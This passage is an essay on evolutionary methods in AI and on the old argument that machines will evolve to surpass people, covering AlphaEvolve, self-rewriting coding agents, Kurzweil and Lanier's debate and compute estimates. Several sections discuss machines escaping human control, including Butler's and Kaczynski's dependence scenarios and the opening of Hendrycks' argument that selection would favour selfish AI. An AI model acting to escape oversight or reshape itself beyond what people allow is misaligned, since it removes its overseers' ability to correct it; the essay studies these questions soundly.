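Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement concerned the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres.

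Other researchers have credited similar searches with new results. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve to find structures that strengthen proofs about how hard it is to solve some problems even approximately. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports tables of zeros and ones that contain many ones but avoid a forbidden pattern.

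Some of AlphaEvolve's results had practical value. A scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another program sped up an operation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%, so AlphaEvolve slightly shortened the training of the models that power it. Google has sold general access to the system since July 2026, according to an update that month to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement.

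These results are historically new, and several are useful, but they are less impressive as novelty in kind. For example, whoever wrote the evaluator for the kissing problem could already describe any possible answer as a list of points that are far enough apart. Liu (2026) observes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that such systems work best when a computer can calculate the objective as a number, and that they search a narrow space someone has fixed in advance.

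### Would simple sampling do as well?

A system like AlphaEvolve combines a strong language model, an evaluator, expert advice in the prompt and an evolving population, so we can't tell from its successes how much the population contributes. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this with two much simpler methods. One asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other generates programs in batches and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. The second method has inheritance but no selection for fitness until the final choice.

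They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of the AlphaEvolve problems. Each method had $20 per problem and used models from the same family. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sampling in batches did so on six. The table shows four of the nine, with AlphaEvolve's results for reference.

| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Batches |
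|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Human choices made a larger difference. On the uncertainty inequality, every method improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs when its prompt included the usual expert hints, but in only one of three without them. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that these systems have a "confined" kind of open-endedness, because people still set the search space.

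The comparison is limited because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and $20 pays for only a short search. AlphaEvolve did far better than all three on the kissing number, although it probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. But larger budgets do not always favour elaborate evolution. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic agent made up of provers that work independently. Each one drafts a proof, checks it with the proof-checking language Lean, and uses the error messages to revise it. Gideoni and colleagues report that a very simple pipeline in that study was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

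Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such systems. Edits that changed a program's structure were more likely than average to raise its score, but the most common edits only tuned numerical settings. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same line of descent. For mathematical problems, the researchers also took programs from the middle of a run and let a standard optimiser adjust their numbers, with only 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, the result equalled or beat the best program from the whole run, so much of the apparent invention late in those runs was ordinary tuning.

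### Agents that rewrite their own code

The evidence for selection is stronger when improvements have to build on each other. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. Each agent produces offspring by rewriting its own code. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested each change instead (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025).

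They began with one simple agent that could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The system then went through the following cycle 80 times:

- It picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring had the best chance, but any agent in the archive could be picked.
- The parent examined records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code.
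- The new agent tried ten tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and then more if it did well.
- If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it had scored lower than its parent.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks from open-source projects, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file. They had also begun making several attempts at a task and using a language model to choose the best. The first agent lacked these features, but people who build coding agents by hand were already familiar with them.

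Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. Polyglot is a second benchmark, with tasks in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
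| Always modifies the newest agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, a bad change handicapped every later agent, and the system barely improved. Always choosing the best agent worked much better but still did worse than the full method, possibly in part because two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, much as a harmful mutation came just before EQU in one Avida population. Agents also improved more when they wrote their own changes than when the first agent wrote them all.

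A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the difference between 39.0% and 39.7% means little. The drop to 23.0% is much harder to dismiss. It is consistent with the success of simple sampling, because a language model can write a complete circle-packing program in one attempt, whereas the best coding agent accumulated several features that had to work together.

People decided what counted as an improvement. They wrote the benchmarks, filtered SWE-bench to remove unsolvable tasks, and set a fixed rule for choosing parents. The agents could not retrain their underlying language model. Their improvements did carry over to other tests. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. This is good evidence of a general gain in coding ability, but the agents never chose a goal other than coding.

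### Evolving the way agents change

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn an agent's failures into instructions for improving it. It also relied on an overlap between the task and the method, since an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting its own code. Evolving an agent to write better poetry would not improve its ability to rewrite its code in this way.

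In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine both abilities in one editable program, called a hyperagent. One part performs the task, and another, the meta agent, rewrites the whole program, including itself. This resembles Taylor's proposal for artificial organisms that carry the instructions for varying their own code.

The hyperagents learned to predict whether conferences would accept research papers and to design rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. On new papers, the median accuracy of the best agents rose from 0% to 71%, though the 0% is misleading because the first agent answered in the wrong format. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks reached 59%, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the meta agent could not change, the median stayed at 0%.

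Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had learned something general about making improvements. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to produce an agent that could grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task new to the meta agent.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Only the part that performs tasks | 10 points |
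| Only the meta agent | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The evolved meta agents had acquired two features nobody had asked for, a record of past scores and a memory in which they wrote down what had worked and why. This is a clear case of evolution improving the source of variation, but the size of the gain should be interpreted carefully. The first grading agent also scored zero because of its format, so part of the 62 points came from fixing that. An unevolved hyperagent that could change itself for 200 rounds reached 61%, compared with 64% for those that started from earlier runs, and the difference was again not significant. The earlier evolution seems to have helped hyperagents improve sooner more than it raised the scores they could eventually reach.

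Hyperagents still had fixed tasks and tests, and in the main experiments they could not change how the system chose parents. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

### Trial and evaluation

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a June 2026 speech that discovery requires a system to try things and evaluate the results. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he wants AI to manage variation, evaluation and selective retention by itself over long periods. He objects that standard neural networks get most of their random variation at the start of training and can later lose the ability to learn.

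Gideoni and colleagues' results are compatible with this argument. Their simple methods omit most of the evolutionary machinery but still run and evaluate every program and keep the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine also supports Sutton's argument, because it made little progress when it stopped retaining good variants. His complaint about rigidity also applies to AlphaEvolve and both of Zhang's systems, because the language model that proposes the changes learns nothing permanent from the programs that accumulate in the database or archive.

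AI's mathematical results in 2026 are a harder challenge to the view that discovery needs an evolving population. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used a construction from algebraic number theory, and Liu writes that many mathematicians thought the method novel enough for a top journal. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Liu credits the first result to a language model and the second to a mathematician working with one, and places both in a different era from AlphaEvolve's search through a fixed space.

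These proofs show that AI can produce historically new and valuable mathematics without a population of competing programs. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture also did more than improve a number that somebody had already chosen to measure. Boden would probably have called it combinational, because the surprise lay in connecting two existing fields, number theory and plane geometry. Some AI results have been less original. One of the Erdős problems that a model solved in January 2026 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test, and some researchers suspected that ideas behind ten results OpenAI announced in August came from their own unpublished work.

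The quality of the feedback also limits how well trial and evaluation work. Lean can show exactly where a proof fails, whereas an experiment in training an AI model is slow and expensive, and a small gain may be due to chance. Evolution has the same difficulty because selection depends on accurate scores. Gideoni and colleagues used evolution to design ways of calling a language model to solve competition problems. Because each design got only a few noisy tests, the search tended to pick designs that had been lucky.

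### Is it still neo-Darwinian?

A language model's edits break the neo-Darwinian rule that variation arises without foresight. The model reads the program, its score and sometimes an account of what went wrong, and its training on human code makes useful changes much more likely than they would be by chance. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 20% to 50% with only 80 new agents, whereas Avida populations tried millions of genotypes. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but blind changes to a coding agent's source code would be very unlikely to produce several working features in 80 attempts.

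A language model can break the neo-Darwinian rule without knowing which changes will work, because the rule concerns whether usefulness affects which variations arise. The model's guesses are unreliable, and only about half of the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run could still edit code, but an unreliable guess can still be much better than chance. Turing's experimenter, who traces a weakness and thinks of a mutation to fix it, would also guess wrong sometimes.

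These systems are therefore not neo-Darwinian, but they are still evolutionary in the broader sense because they combine variation, selection and inheritance. Hyperagents also inherit written lessons from their ancestors' experience, which makes their inheritance more like human culture than genetics.

Although the proposals draw on human knowledge, people may not have already written down the results. The models in Gideoni and colleagues' study had finished learning from text in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve was announced, yet simple sampling matched some of AlphaEvolve's new bounds. Human knowledge made good programs easier to find, and the evaluator identified which ones worked.

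Using a language model may also make some programs harder to find. Thompson's circuit and the bent-wire antenna came from random changes made without regard to how engineers usually work. A language model tends to propose what a programmer might write, which helps when good solutions resemble existing code. When they don't, this tendency can steer the search away from them, and someone looking for a more unusual solution may do better with a method that relies less on existing code.

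## The argument that machines will evolve to surpass human beings

Evolution without foresight produced the human brain, and computers can copy and test candidates much faster than animals can breed. Many people have concluded that machines will overtake us. In its simplest form, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Blind evolution produced human intelligence.
2. Computers can run such a process, or a better one, far faster than nature did.
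3. So machines will become more intelligent than people.

Nobody in this debate denies that human intelligence evolved, but people disagree about what follows from that. The argument concludes that machines will surpass people, but its premises support at most machines that equal them. To fill this gap, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) cites the advantages of electronics in *One Half of an Argument*. He wrote that circuits already ran at least ten million times as fast as the connections between neurons, and that machines can copy knowledge directly to each other, while people have to learn it.

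### From Butler to Kurzweil

Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, argued in 1863 that machines would evolve to surpass people, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In a newspaper letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he pointed out that the pocket watch had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He thought machines were advancing much faster than animals or plants ever had. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he wrote. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he recommended destroying every machine immediately.

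In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country have destroyed their newer machines after reading a treatise on the danger they posed. Its author answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. He argues that red clover needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system, and people do for machines what bees do for clover. He also thinks people cannot easily stop, because anyone who keeps using inferior machines loses to rivals with better ones. Butler may not have been entirely serious, and the novel includes a reply that machines are only extra limbs. Still, he described what we would now call a breeder scenario, although in his version competition leaves the breeders little choice.

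Butler did not explain how a machine could make something more complicated than itself. This seems impossible at first, since the machine needs a full description of the product as well as the equipment to follow it. In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed a way round the problem. His imaginary machine has three parts:

- A constructor, A, builds any machine from a description.
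- A copier, B, duplicates descriptions.
- A controller, C, makes A build the new machine and B copy the description, and then puts the copy inside the new machine.

Let φ(X) be the description of a machine X. If A + B + C contains φ(A + B + C), it builds another A + B + C with the same description inside, which can then do the same. If it instead contains φ(A + B + C + F), where F is any extra device, it builds A + B + C + F, which is more complicated than its parent and passes F on to its own offspring. A random change to the part of the description that covers F produces a new device that later generations inherit. Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Cells likewise both follow the instructions in DNA and copy it.

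He concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build things as complex as themselves or more so. He did not say exactly where the threshold lies or how to measure complexity. His result shows that machines could evolve, but a machine that can build a more complex one won't necessarily tend to build a more intelligent one. Tierra's programs could copy themselves and grow, but they stopped producing useful variants.

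Later, the roboticist Hans Moravec treated evolution as proof that intelligence is possible. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes a 1976 passage in which he compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had mastered before people did. Moravec expected engineers to retrace evolution's stages. In his book *Robot* (1999), he forecast machines with the abilities of a lizard by about 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human being by 2040.

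The historian George Dyson borrowed Butler's title for a book in 1997. He thought intelligence might arise in the world's computer networks without anyone designing it, and wrote that "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines". Kurzweil sees technology as a continuation of evolution, in which each stage creates better methods for making the next. The first steps of life took billions of years, the main animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Early technology took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took only a few. Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to dominate by perhaps 2040 or 2050.

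Kurzweil explicitly rejected the idea that people could set up a huge genetic algorithm and wait for human-level intelligence to evolve. "Evolution" can therefore mean a particular kind of software, unplanned change in a network, or the whole history of technology, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that start from the evolution of human intelligence. The first is that producing human-level intelligence cannot be extremely hard if a blind process did it, so engineers will probably do it too, by whatever method. This argument needs some independent reason to be optimistic about engineers, and someone optimistic enough about engineers does not need the evidence from evolution. The second, more specific argument is that genetic algorithms on fast enough computers will soon be able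 to repeat what natural selection did.

To test this, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to simulate all the nervous systems that evolution has produced. They reasoned that engineers can skip most of the rest of evolution. For example, computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Insects alive at one time | 10¹⁹ |
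| Neurons in each, on a generous assumption | 10⁵ |
| Neurons in all animals, allowing ten times the insect total | 10²⁵ |
| Speed-up needed to fit a billion years into one year | 10⁹ |
| Operations per second to simulate one neuron | 1 to 10¹⁰, depending on the detail |

Multiplying the last three rows gives between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a year. Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, but their own figures for neurons imply a minimum of 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, which would raise the top speed to about 10³¹ after a century. A data centre with a million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach 10²¹, which is still ten trillion times slower than the minimum requires.

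An engineer could avoid much of this work. Natural selection is not directed at intelligence and often works against it, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much of evolution is also spent on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could instead set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom say that such savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good way to tell which.

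The answer depends almost entirely on how much computation engineers could save, which is unknown. To run the process on 10²¹ operations per second, they would have to reduce the computation required by 13 orders of magnitude in the least demanding case and 23 in the most demanding. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would make it possible already, while a reduction of 10 would not be enough in either case.

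The estimate also leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature and need far less computation. This is plausible if a person can write suitable tests. But the artificial worlds that reached a novelty plateau were also simple, which may be part of the reason they did. If intelligence requires a physically realistic world, simulating one could take an impossible amount of computation. Robots could use the real world without simulating it, but they would have to learn and reproduce at its pace, so important steps might take millions of years.

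Computers can therefore run evolution faster than nature, in the sense that digital generations are short, but nobody has shown that they can repeat the part of evolution that produced human intelligence. The argument depends heavily on the words "or a better one".

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

The estimate of the computation required assumes that evolution needed only one planet to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom question how anyone could know this. Intelligent observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is an observation selection effect, because planets where intelligence failed to evolve have nobody to observe the failure.

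If intelligence is that rare, repeating Earth's history once in a computer would almost certainly fail. Whether our existence counts against this possibility depends on an unsettled question about probability. Philosophers have two leading rules for such cases:

- The Self-Sampling Assumption, or SSA, tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings.
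- The Self-Indication Assumption, or SIA, adds that people who know they exist should favour theories on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Each person knows these rules but cannot see anyone else.

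| Rule | Before learning the room number | After learning that it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Heads and tails are equally likely | Heads is 100 times as likely |
| SSA with SIA | Tails is 100 times as likely | Heads and tails are equally likely |

Under SSA, everyone is in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Under SIA, tails is initially much more likely because it creates 100 times as many people, but learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels that advantage.

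SSA makes our existence uninformative about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve if the group consists of evolved intelligent beings, since all of them come from planets where it did. By contrast, someone who follows SIA should be almost certain that evolving intelligence is not that hard, because there would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us if it were easy. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would overwhelm even evidence favouring the hard case by a trillion trillion to one. They also note that people who follow SIA should be certain that infinitely many observers like them exist, provided they give the idea any chance at all to begin with. Many people would take that as a reason to distrust SIA.

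Those who reject SIA need other evidence. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find at least one intelligent species in their planet's history, but not several lineages that became clever separately. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants are closer relatives of ours, but they too became clever separately. Without any training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

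These cases suggest that memory and tool use are not the steps that make human intelligence hard to evolve. They are weaker evidence about whatever separates a crow's intelligence from a mathematician's, because the animals' way of thinking might not scale up, just as a chess program's methods don't help with most other tasks. All these lineages also inherited neurons from shared ancestors, and neurons evolved only once as far as Shulman and Bostrom know, so their origin could have been extraordinarily lucky. They conclude that intelligence could still be exceedingly hard to evolve, but that the evolutionary record rules out many particular reasons why it might be.

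This question matters less for machine intelligence than it did in 2012. Engineers have since built systems that write large programs and help prove famous theorems. The selection effect does not weaken that evidence, because people would exist to see the result whether such systems were easy or hard to build.

### Lanier's attack

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, attacked the idea that machines would evolve past us. Wired printed the essay that December with the subtitle "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines", according to Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008).

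Lanier used the term "cybernetic totalism" for a set of beliefs he found among his colleagues. He wrote that they thought of people as patterns of information and believed that something like Darwin's theory explained all creativity. Some also expected ever faster computers to take control of the physical world, perhaps around 2020. In his view, this expectation relied on Darwin's theory because people had shown no sign of being able to write the first program clever enough to design its successors, so his colleagues hoped the software would evolve by itself.

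Lanier said he was not a creationist and thought evolution alone had been enough to produce people. But he wrote of Darwin, "I won't count on him to write code", and objected to giving up on understanding a problem and waiting for software to evolve a solution.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of Lanier's targets, had long argued that people are a kind of robot designed by natural selection, as The American Prospect noted in a review of the essay. McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, quotes part of Dennett's reply, in which he asked whether Lanier thought the totalists' dream was impossible or feared that it might succeed. Dennett suggested that the best reading was that the dream is mistaken but that people who believe in it may create something else that is evil. That fits Lanier's complaint that people who believe in intelligent machines put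 up with bad software and stop taking responsibility for it. Dennett also told Lanier, more rudely, to "grow up and do some real criticism", as quoted in Du Pasquier's mailing-list post *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI* (2002).

According to Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks called Lanier "a closet Searlean", after the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. The charge is reasonable, since Lanier said his refusal to extend empathy to computers rested partly on faith. But a machine could surpass people at every task without having any experiences, so Brooks's remark doesn't address Lanier's technical objections, several of which Kurzweil took up.

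### The missing wheel

Lanier thought evolution was "brilliant at optimizing, but stupid at strategizing". It had produced marvellous feet, claws and fins, but not the wheel, which would benefit many animals. He was describing the problem of local optima. Small changes can improve a leg, but the changes needed to turn a leg into a wheel would probably make the animal worse at moving.

Kurzweil replied that wheel-like structures exist at the scale of proteins and that larger wheels are not much use without roads. The wheel is also a poor example because a living wheel would have to spin freely while receiving blood and nerve signals through its axle. Its absence may therefore reflect a problem with materials as much as a problem with evolutionary search.

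Kurzweil also answered that evolution produced a lot of wheels indirectly, by producing people. Here he comes close to conceding Lanier's point, because people invented wheels by thinking about them. If everything that people design counts as a product of evolution, it is trivially true that machines will evolve, and nobody can use evolutionary theory to predict how. Lanier allowed that rational thought might have originated in a Darwinian process but work in a way that Darwin's theory doesn't explain.

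The two men agreed on the technical point, since Kurzweil accepted that a huge genetic algorithm left to itself would get stuck. Methods developed since then support this view, because the more successful ones change either what selection rewards, as novelty search does, or the source of variation, as AlphaEvolve does.

### A decade of evolved software

Lanier objected on empirical grounds that people around the world had spent more than a decade evolving software without producing anything that would make software in general better. He had taken part himself and found some isolated results impressive.

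Kurzweil disputed Lanier's claim that software hardly improves. A $5,000 speech recogniser in 1985 had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and could not follow continuous speech, but by 2001 a $50 one could follow it and had a vocabulary of 100,000 words. His teams of three or four programmers did in a few months what would have taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. These are good replies to Lanier, but they don't show that evolved software had helped, because Kurzweil credited better tools and libraries of reusable code, which people had written.

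Software that writes software has since become ordinary. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The same month, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

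These figures are compatible because Anthropic counted code by who wrote it, while Google DeepMind counted changes by whether a person was involved. If an engineer tells a model what to build, rejects the first attempt and accepts the second, the code counts as AI-written and the change as human-steered. Producing 45 times as much code also does not mean the software is 45 times as good.

If Lanier expected programmers to keep writing most code, he was therefore wrong, but he was right that evolutionary computation would not replace them. Claude is a neural network that was trained on text and feedback, not evolved by mutating programs and keeping the best ones.

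### Brittle software

Lanier also thought that software would hold machines back because it is brittle and "breaks before it bends". A single wrong character can stop a program, and a large program accumulates old parts that don't quite fit together. Faster hardware does not fix this and may make it worse. His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. It took an hour on an old machine but all night on a much faster new one, because the amount of data had grown more than the speed of the connection to the disk.

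Kurzweil pointed to software that lands aircraft and monitors hospital patients with very few failures. He also argued that a complex system does not need an equally complex program. He estimated that the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, yet it produces a brain with 100 trillion connections. This is possible because the genome specifies processes that start at random and organise themselves. Neural networks and genetic algorithms can gain complexity in a similar way, without programmers writing every rule.

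Dyson thought bad code was a reason to expect digital life. He recalled von Neumann's work on building reliable organisms from unreliable components, and argued that crashing programs and ambiguous instructions were pushing computing towards the fault-tolerant methods that succeeded in molecular biology. The analogy is interesting, but faults help evolution only if some faulty versions survive and leave more copies, and after a crash somebody usually just restarts the machine.

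In the mailing-list post *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, Anders Sandberg replied to someone who wanted to grow software with evolutionary algorithms. He agreed that evolved code would not be brittle but doubted that anyone could check or extend it, and asked how people could evolve an operating system or a traffic controller they trusted. Evolved code can be brittle, however, because selection makes a design robust only against the conditions it evolved under, which is why some of Layzell's evolved oscillators were so fragile.

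Lanier's doubt about trust has held up better, and it applies to trained networks as well as evolved ones. A language model rarely stops working because of a misspelt word, so it is less brittle in Lanier's sense, but it may give a plausible wrong answer that can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, complains that such networks are incomprehensible and that engineers cannot take them apart and modify the pieces as they can with other machines. Lanier expected bad software to keep machines weak. Networks that are capable but hard to inspect present a different problem, because people may come to depend on them before they know how they fail.

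### Fast layers and slow layers

Lanier's most original objection concerns speed. He pictured living things and software as made of layers that change at different rates. An operating system changes slowly, while the applications that run on it change quickly. In every example he knew, a layer that could change fast could not change very much. Germs soon evolve resistance to a new drug but would take a very long time to become owls. Programmers could write a small web application quickly, but it looked much like all the others. So he doubted that a fast-changing program could grow until it had an insight and rewrote the system beneath it.

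Kurzweil replied that evolution keeps accelerating because each stage introduces better methods. His examples show faster change, but they move from genes to human tools to computer networks. Genetic evolution did not speed up much. People began to change their tools while their genes stayed almost the same, as we would expect from Lanier's picture of layers.

Recent AI systems also partly fit this picture. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could rewrite their own code but not the underlying language model, so they became much better at programming but remained the same kind of system. The language model is the slow layer, which companies replace every few months at great expense. Most of the large gains in ability come from these replacements.

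But this trade-off does not always hold. A language model can write a poem, a proof and a program within a few minutes with no change to its parameters, so a fast layer can now produce far more variety than Lanier's web applications. AI is also beginning to affect the slow layer, because it writes much of the code at the companies that train new models. Google DeepMind's figures suggest that people were still closely involved in late 2026. If AI systems could design and train their successors without human help, Lanier's objection would fail, because the fast layer would be changing the slow one.

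### Where the progress came from

The methods behind today's AI are mostly not evolutionary. Deep learning, the dominant approach, adjusts the parameters of a neural network by gradient descent. The computer measures the network's error on some examples and calculates, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. It then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Training usually involves one network, without a population of candidates that compete and produce offspring.

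Gradient descent is far more efficient than mutation when the score changes smoothly. Each test gives a genetic algorithm only the candidate's score. With a few times the computation of one test, gradient descent finds which way to move every parameter. In a network with n parameters, a small random change typically gains only about 1/√n as much as an equally large change along the gradient, or about a thousandth as much with a million parameters. Half of all random changes make the score worse. Erden adds that very large networks have spare parameters, which give the process more ways to get off a plateau.

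Evolution is still useful when there is no gradient to follow, as with Layzell's circuits or a program's source code. Its identifiable contributions to recent AI, such as AlphaEvolve's small saving in Gemini's training time, are modest by comparison. Decrypt reported that when one of Google's models scored above the company's earlier trend, Google DeepMind credited more computing power and organisational investment. Gradient training, data, hardware and ordinary engineering clearly account for most of the progress since 2000, though nobody has worked out the exact share due to each.

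Kurzweil expected engineers to work out and copy the methods of the brain's several hundred regions, with the software ready by about 2030. His preferred approach has not been the main one either, since language models learned instead from an enormous amount of human writing. He did list neural networks among useful self-organising methods, so he was closer than anyone relying on genetic algorithms.

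One could reply that the AI industry as a whole evolves, since companies vary their models, customers choose between them, and engineers copy the methods that succeed. This is evolution in the loose sense that bicycles evolved. It may help explain which products spread, but the variations come from people trying to solve a problem, and increasingly from AI systems that people have told to solve it.

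### Surpassing, evolving and escaping

People who claim that machines will evolve to surpass us often add that we will then lose control of them. The main writers disagree about which of these claims are true.

| Writer | Will machines surpass people? | Will they do it by evolving? | Will they escape human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, in 1863 | Yes | Yes, with people as their breeders | Yes |
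| Moravec | Yes, by about the 2040s | Only by engineers retracing evolution's stages | Yes, and he welcomed them as our heirs |
| Kurzweil | Yes, by 2040 or 2050 | Yes, if technology counts as evolution | No, because he counts technology as part of us |
| Lanier | Not without new ideas about software | No | No |

Machines can surpass people without evolving, and at many tasks they already have. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, and it did not get that ability through selection among calculators. Repeating evolution would take a lot of resources, but that is an argument only against expecting machines to surpass us that way.

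Machines could also escape control without evolving. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000), the programmer Bill Joy worried about a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski that he had found in a book by Kurzweil. Kaczynski imagined people handing over more and more decisions because machines made better ones. Eventually society would be too complicated for people to run, and they could not switch the machines off without destroying themselves. The machines in this story don't have to copy themselves or compete. Butler described a similar dependence in *Erewhon*, where people keep building machines because they can no longer manage without them.

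Lanier thought people would keep control in every likely case. He imagined tiny robots spreading everywhere and saw three possibilities: they run old software, they evolve as slowly as living things and "don't do much for millions of years", or they do new things soon but depend on people. He left out the case that worried Joy, in which robots do new things soon without depending on people. His second possibility also conflicts with his own example of germs. Germs have not turned into owls, but they can evolve resistance to a new drug within a few years, without becoming more intelligent than the doctors trying to control them.

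## Would natural selection make AI systems selfish?

A germ that has evolved resistance to a drug is harder to control than its ancestors were, although it has no intentions. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection could make AI systems harder to control too. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and his argument has three premises:

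1. Natural selection acts on any population that meets three conditions, and AI systems meet them.
2. Competition between companies and between states will make this selection strong and leave people little room to steer it.
3. Natural selection usually favours traits that spread their bearers at the expense of others.

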